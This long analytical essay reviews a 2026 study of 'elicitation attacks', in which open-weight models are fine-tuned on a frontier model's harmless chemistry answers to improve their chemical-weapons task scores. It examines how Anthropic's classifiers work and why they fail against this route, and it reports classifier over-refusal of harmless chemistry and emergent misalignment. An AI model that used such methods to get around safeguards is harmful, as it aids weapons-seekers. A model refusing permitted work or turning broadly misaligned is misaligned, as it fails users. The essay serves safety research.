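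These results don't show how much of Claude 4 Opus's own lead over the original Llama was closed by fine-tuning. The earlier argument about danger levels assumed that this share stays roughly constant as teachers improve. If Claude 4 Opus scores about 1.8 times as far above the original Llama as Claude 3.5 Sonnet does, then Llama closed the same share of its teacher's lead both times, and the assumption holds. If Claude 4 Opus is further ahead than that, Llama closed a smaller share of its lead, even though Llama itself improved more. Kaunismaa and colleagues reasonably used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the comparison throughout so that their results would be comparable with one another, but the main text therefore doesn't answer this question.

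The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* concludes from these trends that the threat will worsen over time. That is likely if the student model stays the same, but less obvious if an attacker can download a better open-weight model every few months, because a stronger student has less to learn from a given teacher. The experiment varied the teacher and held the student fixed, so it doesn't show whether the attack adds more or less capability when both improve together.

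### How firm the numbers are

The average gain comes from only eight tasks, all taken from one earlier study and all about chemical weapons. Results vary so much from task to task that a different set of eight might give a noticeably different average. On some tasks the gain kept growing with more training data, while on others it levelled off early.

The paper's error estimates include a standard error of 3.6 points for the 33.7% result, which implies a range of roughly 27% to 41%. The 38.8% figure falls inside that range, so the difference between the two could be chance. The text accompanying the results doesn't make clear whether the standard error reflects only the variation between repeated answers to the same eight tasks. If it does, the uncertainty about other tasks would be additional.

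The evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. All four models, from three developers, improved on both measures, and the controls did not reproduce the improvement. The four results are only partly independent, because they share the same tasks, teacher and scoring. A flaw in the judge that favoured Claude-like answers would have raised all of them. Still, it isn't plausible that all four models improved purely by accident.

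As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a repeat of the measurement, though researchers do cite the study. For example, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, list it among the threats that motivate their method for making an open-weight model resist later training in a forbidden subject. But they assume an attacker who trains the model on material from the forbidden subject itself, so their experiments don't test the claim that harmless material from a neighbouring subject is enough.

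It is not very surprising that no one has replicated the study. Its tasks and rubrics are secret, so another group would have to write its own, find people qualified to check them and take responsibility for a model that had become better at weapons chemistry. A group could do part of the work more safely by fine-tuning a model on ordinary chemistry and testing it on difficult but harmless procedures whose answers chemists already know. This would show whether the gain in chemistry is real, though not whether it extends to weapons.

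### The gap since then

The more serious limitation is the study's age. Models that anyone can download have since overtaken its student models, which date from 2024, and apparently one of its teachers as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of general capability. Claude 4 Opus, the teacher behind the 71.1% figure, scores 143.4 on it. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6. An open-weight Qwen model from July 2025, half a year before the study came out, scored 145.8, although its margin of error overlaps heavily with that of Claude 4 Opus.

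The study's published percentages are for older models that an attacker would no longer choose. A leading open-weight model downloaded today may well be more capable before any fine-tuning than those models were after the attack, though the index measures general ability, and a model may be relatively weaker or stronger at weapons chemistry.

Closed models have also improved. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail them. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka took its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

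Such figures depend on the date chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. It will shrink again with the next strong open-weight release. The other major open-weight models that Raschka lists were between 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024) and 175 days (Ergo) behind at launch. Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The two approaches roughly agree that open-weight models follow the public frontier by a few months. Companies may also have stronger unreleased models, as Raschka points out, but outsiders cannot collect training answers from those.

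Open-weight models trail closed ones by different amounts in different subjects. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity than the general indexes show. In biology the gap was already small in the summer of 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test OpenAI ran before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that August. The questions covered the practical know-how and troubleshooting that dangerous biological work requires. The open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and the best models of either kind came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. There seems to be no comparable public figure for chemical weapons.

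The attack closes a share of the gap between the models, so the same 40% adds fewer points when the gap is narrower. As a crude estimate from Raschka's figures, the attack would move Kimi K3.1 Pro forward by about 37 days if progress on the index were steady and the attack still closed 40% of the gap. Both conditions are guesses, and the index isn't about chemistry. But the estimate suggests that where open-weight developers are only a few months behind in a subject, an attacker could gain more by waiting for their next release than by using the attack. The attack would matter more in a subject where open-weight models lag badly, for instance because their developers had deliberately kept the dangerous material out of training.

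A new study could not simply reuse Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the comparison. Current open-weight models may outscore it on some of the eight tasks, and on those tasks the formula for the share of the gap recovered would give meaningless results. If a current frontier model were the comparison instead, a very small gap would make small gains look large. With a gap of 1.2 points, like the one in OpenAI's biology test, a one-point gain would count as 83% of the gap recovered, though hardly anyone could tell the answers apart. A repeat with today's models would need to publish the scores alongside the percentages.

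## Why harmless training text could improve harmful answers

The open-weight models in the January study wrote better answers to weapons questions after training on harmless text. Fine-tuning may have brought out chemistry knowledge that the models already had but rarely used well. It may have taught them something new, such as how to plan a procedure. Or it may only have taught them to sound like a frontier model, which a judge could mistake for better chemistry. These explanations imply different results if researchers change the training text.

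| Explanation | If the text has the same style but a distant subject | If the answers come from a stronger frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out existing knowledge | Small gain | Larger gain, up to the limit of what the student already knows |
| Teaching scientific skill | Large gain if the skill is general, small if it belongs to one subject | Larger gain |
| Imitating style | About the same gain | Little change, unless the judge prefers the newer model's style |

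### The test against style

Kaunismaa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers about several subjects, some close to the weapons tasks and some distant from them. Text from distant subjects produced about half the gain of the most closely related text, or less, even though the answers were similar in length and formatting across subjects. If Llama had gained only by copying Claude's style, the subject should hardly have mattered. The researchers concluded that imitating a frontier model's style is not enough to explain the improvement.

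That is good evidence that style isn't the whole explanation, but style could still be part of it. Text on distant subjects also raised the score somewhat. If style caused all of that rise, it could account for up to half of the gain from closely related text. The true share is probably lower, since the distant text may also have taught Llama something useful.

The test also can't rule out that the improvement came from learning how chemists write. Their procedures give quantities, temperatures, times and a fixed order of steps. A model could learn to include these details without learning the right values, and text about a distant subject would not teach it to do so. Since the study's judge missed about half of the planted mistakes, it might score a procedure highly for following this style even if the numbers were wrong.

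Researchers could settle this with a further control: training a model on harmless chemistry answers that keep their form but have scrambled facts, then testing it on ordinary chemistry. If the score rose almost as much as with correct answers, the model would mostly have learned how to write procedures. If the gain disappeared, the facts must have mattered.

The results with stronger teachers give a little more evidence that style doesn't explain the higher scores. Some of the judge's reference answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if answers scored higher because they resembled the references, that model should have been the best teacher, but Claude 4 Opus was much better. The judge may have scored the newer model's writing style higher, but the more likely reason is that its answers contained better chemistry.

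The distant-subject result is also some evidence against the version of the teaching explanation in which Llama picked up a general scientific skill, such as reasoning carefully about evidence. Llama should have been able to learn much of that skill from other scientific subjects. Whatever it learned seems to have been fairly specific to subjects close to the target.

### Drawing out or teaching

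It is much harder to tell whether Llama already had the relevant knowledge. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain why it matters for safety whether a model already has a capability or has to learn it. Someone with little data or computing power may be able to draw out a capability the model already has. Installing one it lacks takes more information, so the barrier is higher and easier to predict. Yet the two cases can look identical beforehand, because a model that has a capability but never shows it scores the same as a model without it.

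Donoway and colleagues, who work at Berkeley and Anthropic, propose measuring how much information a model absorbs during training. Just before the model trains on each answer, they record how badly it predicts that answer, as a cost in bits. They add up these costs and subtract what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

absorbed information = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) − *n* × *L*

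Here *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the costs of the *n* training answers, and *L* is the average cost of a new answer after training.

Suppose models A and B both start at 6 bits per answer and finish at 2. Over four training answers, A takes 6, 2, 2 and 2 bits, while B takes 6, 6, 5 and 3. Four answers at the final rate would take 8 bits, so A has absorbed 12 − 8 = 4 bits and B has absorbed 20 − 8 = 12. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but A needed only one example to reach its final score, which suggests that it already had the ability and only needed to be shown what to do.

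Experiments support the idea. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several model families, reports that drawing out a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Sometimes a single example is enough to draw out a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, out of billions in a typical model, recovered up to half of the difference between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

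The main text of the January study reports scores, not measurements of this kind, and the scores fit both explanations. As training data increased, scores on some weapons tasks leveled off early, which suggests that the knowledge was already there, while scores on others kept rising, which looks more like teaching. But Donoway and colleagues point out that models also learn the format of an answer quickly, before its substance, so an early plateau could come from format alone.

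The results with stronger teachers also leave open whether Llama learned something new or just made better use of what it already knew. Its existing knowledge was the same in every run, so its larger gains from newer models suggest that it was learning something from them. But a clearer demonstration might also draw out more of what a student already knows. The textbook control, though weak, slightly favors this second explanation, since the textbooks contained plenty of chemistry to learn.

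A more direct test would use short factual questions about harmless chemistry. Researchers could ask the original model each question many times. If it sometimes answered correctly and the fine-tuned model always did, fine-tuning would have made existing knowledge more reliable. If the original model never answered correctly in hundreds of attempts and the fine-tuned model usually did, the case that fine-tuning taught new knowledge would be much stronger.

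Many facts would probably fall between those extremes. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked a model as it learned the codes for terms in a medical vocabulary. When the model already weakly associated a term with its code, it reached 100% accuracy by the tenth pass through the data. It was still learning the other pairs at the twentieth. Drawing out half-known facts and teaching new ones may therefore be two ends of a scale, and a collection of chemistry answers could do both.

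The name "elicitation attack" suggests that the training draws out abilities the fine-tuned model already has. But Kaunismaa and colleagues also write that the attack seeks to "transfer the scientific capabilities" of the frontier model, which suggests teaching new ones. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against assuming that training on examples only elicits, since good enough examples may pass on behaviour that the model would not have produced itself. It is safest to treat "elicitation" as the attack's name and not as a finding about how it works.

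### Subliminal learning

Readers sometimes take the January result for an instance of subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers. Fine-tuning raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%.

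The effect appeared reliably only when the teacher and student started from the same base model, and so the same weights, or from closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If the teacher acquires its trait through a small change *d* in its weights, its outputs shift by *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how a model's outputs respond to small weight changes. In the simple case where the student minimises its squared error in copying those outputs, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between that direction and the teacher's change is *d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|², which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the text is about. This argument uses the same *J* for both models, which is justified only if they start from the same weights.

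Later work suggests the condition is less absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number sequences and counted how many students developed a stronger preference than every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did (median gain 35.3 percentage points), compared with 14% when the two had different architectures (median gain 2.5 points).

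Results for larger models conflict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. But in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on numbers generated by a Qwen model that preferred cats named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none, while a Qwen student trained on the same numbers did so in 57% to 80%. The same paper cites work in which preferences transferred between model families through ordinary prose, which seems to transmit them better than numbers do.

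Subliminal learning can pass on skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then fine-tuned a student model that was a copy of the original on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to between 44% and 60%, depending on the set-up. A student from a different model family did not improve. A wholly new skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, did not pass through the teacher's written text. It passed in part only when the student was also given the probabilities that the teacher assigned to possible next words.

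Claude and the four open-weight models in the January study come from different developers, so subliminal learning could have contributed only weakly, if at all. The distant-subject test is further evidence against it, because a hidden signal from Claude should have been present in its answers on every subject, but those on distant subjects helped much less. A hidden signal is also not needed to explain the results, since anyone reading the answers could see the chemistry. By contrast, when Cloud and colleagues announced the owl experiment in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), they reported that neither they nor the models they tried could reliably find the trait in the training data.

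### Emergent misalignment

People also confuse the January result with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended violence or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

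The training changed the model's inclination. The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the behaviour to a pattern of internal activity that is present before any fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned behaviour.

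The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, so they would have been poor assistants for someone planning a weapon. By contrast, the models in the January study had already been altered not to refuse, and their training answers were honest and helpful. A model that doesn't refuse may still leave out detail, so a greater willingness to give detail could explain some of the gain. But the training answers on distant subjects were just as detailed and should have encouraged the same willingness.

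### Anthropic's September 2026 statement

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is mostly a set of case studies, but it includes a broader claim about distillation. In discussing campaigns by Chinese AI companies to copy Claude, Anthropic says that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities, including biological and cyber ones, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. It explains that distillation captures general reasoning ability, which improves performance on nearly every task.

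Almost none of the evidence for this is public. Anthropic attributes the finding to its own research on distillation, but the passage doesn't name the models, describe the tests or give the size of any gain. The finding probably doesn't just restate the January study, which tested chemistry but not biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic is well placed to run such experiments, but it also has a commercial interest in findings about distillation. For now, the statement is a reason to investigate, but it only weakly supports any particular estimate of the danger.

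It also fits poorly with the January results. If general reasoning transferred dangerous capability between fields, training Llama on Claude's answers about distant subjects should have helped more than it did.

The two can be partly reconciled. Anthropic says the campaigns sought coding ability, among other things, and finding or exploiting software flaws largely involves reading and writing code. If coding exchanges improved cyber capability, that would be transfer between neighbouring subjects, which is what the January study found. The copiers also collected Claude's written-out reasoning, which may be useful in more fields than finished answers are. And "little" could still mean many exchanges. The largest campaign involved more than 151 million, so if one in a thousand had touched on biology, that would be about 151,000.

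The biological half of the claim is harder to reconcile with the January study, because general coding and reasoning exchanges have little to do with laboratory work. Anthropic could make this half much easier to assess, without revealing anything dangerous, by publishing how much biology the exchanges contained, how the student model scored before and after distillation, and whether the gain remained when the researchers removed all the biology.

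## What output safeguards prevented and what they did not

Frontier developers protect their models mainly by keeping dangerous answers from reaching users. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this protection by comparing training on harmless answers with training on openly dangerous ones, which a safeguarded model should refuse to give. They also tried the attack on a system guarded by Anthropic's classifiers.

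### How a safeguard decides

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself on harmful requests until declining becomes its most likely response. The model may still comply, and unusual wording can make a refusal less likely. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), widely known jailbreaks get past the refusals of most current models that have no classifiers.

A classifier separately scores how likely a request or answer is to be harmful, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives (harmful text that gets through) but increases false positives (harmless text that the system blocks).

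Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous. At a strict threshold, the classifier catches 99 of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. At a looser threshold, it catches 90 and blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, or about 500. The strict threshold therefore catches nine more dangerous requests but blocks about 9,500 more harmless ones. At either threshold, most of the blocked requests are harmless.

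Anthropic built its classifiers to withhold the information needed to make a chemical or biological weapon. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said it expected attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the forbidden questions in a subject.

### The system the study tested

The guarded system and the eight weapons tasks both came from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study led by Mrinank Sharma. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the model may help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a rule that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled category in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Anthropic used the rules to generate artificial training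 examples for two classifiers, one that reads the user's request and one that reads the answer as the model writes it.

In Anthropic's automated tests, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing power, and it refused about 19 more of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points.

The 0.38% figure seems small, but few of those users were probably asking about chemistry. The system refused 26.05% of a set of difficult chemistry exam questions. When Kaunismaa and colleagues asked it how to make harmless substances, it refused 99.92% of their questions. It even refused elementary chemistry questions. They used a demonstration version, which may have been stricter than the one behind the 0.38% figure.

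A low average refusal rate across all users can hide how often the classifiers block chemists. If 20 of every 10,000 conversations are about chemistry and the classifiers block all 20, the overall refusal rate is only 0.2%, even though chemists can't use the product for chemistry.

The safeguards did not prevent the gain in chemical weapons capability, because the harmless answers they allowed improved the open-weight model about as much as answers from an unguarded model did. Their false refusals seriously hindered honest chemists without protecting against this attack.

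### Harmful and harmless training data

In a separate experiment, Kaunismaa and colleagues estimated how much an attacker loses by training only on harmless answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.3 70B on openly harmful chemical weapons answers and another on harmless chemistry answers, both from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table also includes two reference points that follow from the definition of the gap.

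| What the attacker uses | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Llama without the attack | 0%, by definition |
| Llama trained on harmless answers | 33.7% |
| Llama trained on harmful answers | 50.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without restrictions | 100%, by definition |

The gain was 33.7 from harmless chemistry data and 50.9 from chemical weapons data, a ratio of 0.66. Anthropic's announcement, as relayed in Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Safety Alert* (2026), therefore described harmless chemistry as two-thirds as effective as chemical weapons data. Withholding the harmful answers reduced the gain by about a third.

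This reduction applies to an attacker who would fine-tune a model in either case, perhaps to have a private copy that no developer can cut off. If Claude had no safeguards, someone who only wanted answers could ask it directly and get them at the 100% level, with no reason to fine-tune anything. For that person, safeguards reduce what is available from 100% to 33.7%, a cut of about two-thirds. The announcement's fraction is correct for the two sets of training data, but it could lead readers to underestimate what safeguards achieve overall.

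The experiment simulated a safeguard rather than switching one on and off. Its harmless data represents what an attacker could collect from a model whose safeguards blocked every dangerous answer and nothing else. Real safeguards let some dangerous answers through, which would make the reduction smaller.

In another respect, though, the experiment probably understates the effect of withholding harmful data. The researchers kept the substances in the eight test tasks out of the harmful training data so that the model could not memorise the answers. This was good practice, but a real attacker facing no safeguards would have no such restriction, so harmful data would probably close more than 50.9% of the gap.

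The two-thirds ratio is also imprecise. The harmless result has a standard error of 3.6 points, and if the harmful result has a similar, independent error, the true ratio could be between about 50% and 83%. Fine-tuning on the study's other set of harmless questions closed 38.8% of the gap, which would make the ratio 76%. The researchers were right to use the 33.7% figure, though, because they had prepared the harmless set behind it in much the same way as the harmful set.

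The researchers also point out that improvements in frontier models can outweigh the benefit of withholding harmful answers. Fine-tuning on Claude 4 Opus's harmless answers gave a result of 71.1%, compared with 50.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmful answers.

The comparison can't show whether safeguards had become less effective, because it includes no harmful answers from Claude 4 Opus. If training on those answers again closed about one and a half times as much of the gap as training on harmless ones, it would have closed about 107% of it. Safeguards may remove a third of the gain with each new model, while the remaining two-thirds keeps growing.

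### Why a more accurate classifier would not be enough

A developer can retrain a classifier that a jailbreak has fooled, but in an elicitation attack the classifier may have made no mistake to correct. A student and an attacker can ask the same harmless question and get the same answer. Any rule that considers only the question and the answer must treat them alike, so the developer can't stop the attacker without also refusing the student, however accurate the classifier is.

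A stricter limit on the harm in each answer doesn't solve the problem either. The individual answers in this attack may contain no dangerous information, so such a limit doesn't restrict the harm they can do together. If every answer contained a little dangerous information, a developer could lower the threshold until too little got through to matter.

The ecosystem-level argument is that safety should not be measured only by looking at single outputs or single models. Kaunismaa and colleagues credit this argument to earlier work by David Glukhov and colleagues, and by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The January study adds an experimental example.

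Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude that preventing the attack with classifiers would require developers to block content that looks benign. They are somewhat encouraged that training on distant subjects helped much less, because developers would need to restrict only the subjects closest to the dangerous one.

The subjects closest to chemical weapons include much of the chemistry behind medicines and other everyday products. If one in 10,000 people asking about such a subject were collecting answers for an attack, blocking the subject would stop that person but also turn away the 9,999 others. Developers can turn away fewer harmless users by checking identities, giving trusted users access, or looking for patterns across many requests.

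The argument is convincing for rules that judge each answer separately. A frontier developer can examine several answers together, however, so the argument doesn't show that developers are powerless. It also depends on harmless answers being enough to produce a dangerous improvement, but the study measured only higher scores.

### What blocking the direct route achieves

Output safeguards provide real but incomplete protection. Without them, anyone could get a frontier model's best answer about a chemical weapon just by asking. With them, an attacker who can't find a jailbreak has to collect answers, obtain suitable hardware and know how to fine-tune a model, and still ends up with a model weaker than the frontier model.

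It is also close to what Anthropic set out to achieve. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic said it aimed to put "significant obstacles" in an attacker's way. When it released the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it wanted to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone used them at scale.

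In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says a way around its safeguards is especially worrying when it preserves most of the model's ability and works on many questions in the subject, so that it can support a project lasting months. On current evidence, an elicitation attack does not preserve most of the frontier model's ability, because the open-weight model remains well behind. But it does work on many questions, since the attacker ends up with a private model that will answer follow-up questions indefinitely.

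Making the attack harder also helps less here than it does with jailbreaks. A developer that discovers a jailbreak can block it, and the next attacker has to find another. A fine-tuned model can be copied, so one skilled person could do the work and many others could use the result. Kaunismaa and colleagues don't estimate how many people could carry out the attack, so it's hard to judge how much protection the added difficulty provides.

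### Newer classifiers and their false refusals

Anthropic has since replaced the system the study tested. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The older output classifier evaluated only the answer, and testers had found ways to exploit that.

The new system works in two stages. As Claude writes, it produces internal numbers called activations, and a simple formula known as a linear probe uses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has already computed the activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

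final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives 2, the classifier gives −3 and the threshold is 0, the final score is −0.25 and the user gets an answer. The classifier can correct a false alarm from the probe in this way. In a month-long trial on real traffic, where its verdicts did not affect users, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests, or about one in every 110 that the probe passed to the classifier.

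Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if exploiting it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
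| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest improvement. The evidence for greater security is weaker, because the last rate in that column is based on a single serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. If the final system had been no stronger than the older design, there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious weakness.

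Anthropic says refusals of harmless requests fell by 87% from the original system, based on a comparison of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals across conversations, while the 0.05% is the share of all requests refused, whether or not the refusal was justified. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

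The average may again understate the effect on scientists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, though the second stage should correct some of those errors.

None of these tests measured resistance to elicitation attacks, because the testers were trying to get answers to forbidden questions. Judging answers in context helps classifiers detect hidden requests, but it doesn't help against elicitation attacks in which both the questions and the answers are harmless. More accurate classifiers may even leave attackers more material to collect, since they block fewer harmless questions.

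Anthropic accepted many more false refusals in the most sensitive subjects with Claude Fable 5. At its launch in June 2026, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This restricted public access to knowledge that Fable 5 still had. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%.

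In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. Anthropic said it had started with a wide safety margin, blocking requests that were very probably harmless, so that it could release the model sooner. After the update, Fable 5 could help with more health and educational questions. It still switched to the weaker model for requests in fields such as toxicology and molecular design, which made it unsuitable for professional drug development. Anthropic gave no separate figure for chemistry.

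Later versions continued to block some harmless requests. In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but that the company had widened the safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes strong biology safeguards on the version open to everyone. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to a less restricted version.

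Blocking most of a subject comes closer to what Kaunismaa and colleagues thought a defence would require. If a weaker model answers in place of the strongest one, users can still collect answers for training, but the weaker model limits how good those answers can be. That could still reduce the gain from training considerably, because the study found smaller improvements when weaker models supplied the answers.

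## How far a better written answer is from a usable weapon

Kaunismaa and colleagues graded what their fine-tuned models wrote. Nobody followed the models' instructions in a laboratory, and the researchers didn't compare people with and without a fine-tuned model. Their results show that open-weight models got better at a written test, but the danger depends on how much such a model would help someone who wanted to hurt others.

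### From a score to an attack

A model's score measures how good its text looks to a judge. Uplift, the improvement in what a person can do with the model's help, also depends on what that person already knows and whether they can recognise a wrong answer. An attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, obtains materials and a place to work, makes the weapon without injury or arrest, and then uses it.

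An answer can score higher without helping anyone make a weapon, because the study's judge missed about half of the planted mistakes. But a small improvement in the text could matter a lot to someone who already has the other skills needed.

An invented example shows why the user's skill matters. Suppose a harmless laboratory procedure has ten steps, all of which must go right. A model's instructions for each step are correct 80% of the time before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards, so the chance that all ten are correct rises from about 11% to 35%. A beginner who carries out each step properly 70% of the time would complete the procedure about 3% of the time with perfect instructions. With the model's instructions, the beginner's chance of success rises from 0.3% to 1% after fine-tuning. For a trained chemist who carries out each step properly 95% of the time, it rises from about 6% to 21%.

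Fine-tuning more than triples the chance of success for both people, but the beginner still almost always fails, and a score for the text alone cannot show the difference between the two people. The example ignores second attempts and the possibility of noticing a mistake, which would help both of them and probably help the chemist more.

AI developers' own safety tests have a similar limitation. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions with fixed answers made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Such questions make it easy to compare models over time and between companies, but they don't measure what a person would manage to do with the answers.

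### What Anthropic's risk reports concluded

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, published a few weeks after the study, Anthropic considered individuals and small groups with limited resources who might use its models to obtain known chemical or biological weapons. It rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk in this category as "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic gave priority to biological threats, especially those that could cause a pandemic. It judged chemical weapons less likely to cause harm on a comparable scale. A pathogen can spread from person to person, but a chemical attacker would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. Anthropic also noted that terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have so far been rare and caused limited casualties.

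The "very low" rating covers only catastrophic risk, a term Anthropic generally reserves for the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival or to the stability of global systems. A chemical attack that killed dozens of people would be terrible but fall far short of that standard. The rating is therefore not Anthropic's estimate of the chance that AI helps someone commit a smaller chemical attack, which is the more likely danger raised by the January study.

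The public evidence behind the rating is also mostly about biology. The report summarises five kinds of evidence about its models' ability to help with known weapons, all concerning biological weapons or ordinary biology. The lower priority for chemical weapons is based on the argument about scale and outside experts' advice, not on published measurements of what the models can do in chemistry.

One of the five was a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on a detailed rubric, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Both models had their safeguards removed. Although scores with Opus 4 were about 2.5 times those with only the internet, every participant in the Opus 4 trial made critical errors, and none of their plans would have worked as written.

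Anthropic acknowledges that real danger is hard to estimate from such results. It doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much practical skill matters, and the tests have to use substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

The rating doesn't directly cover an elicitation attack either. It applies to Anthropic's own models and, in Anthropic's view, would apply to the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. But Anthropic said that its more capable models might already significantly help people who have basic technical training, and it relied on classifiers and other protections to keep the risk low. Those protections don't cover a downloaded open-weight model.

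Of the routes in Anthropic's published list, the one most like the January study is an attacker asking about seemingly harmless topics and using the answers in weapons work. Anthropic considered this unlikely to give much help because it had designed its classifiers to limit such tactics. The January study weakens that argument because harmless answers improved a second model's scores, but it doesn't refute the argument, since nobody has measured whether the second model then helps a person.

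Anthropic keeps older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under lighter protections because it believes they could give little help towards a catastrophe, even to attackers with full access to them. In the study, the fine-tuned Llama scored below an unrestricted Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average, even after training on answers from Claude 4 Opus. If Anthropic is right about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the fine-tuned Llama should not pose a catastrophic risk either.

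That reassurance won't last, and may already no longer hold. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude 4 Opus needed the stronger protections, and leading open-weight models have since overtaken it, at least in general capability.

### The August correction

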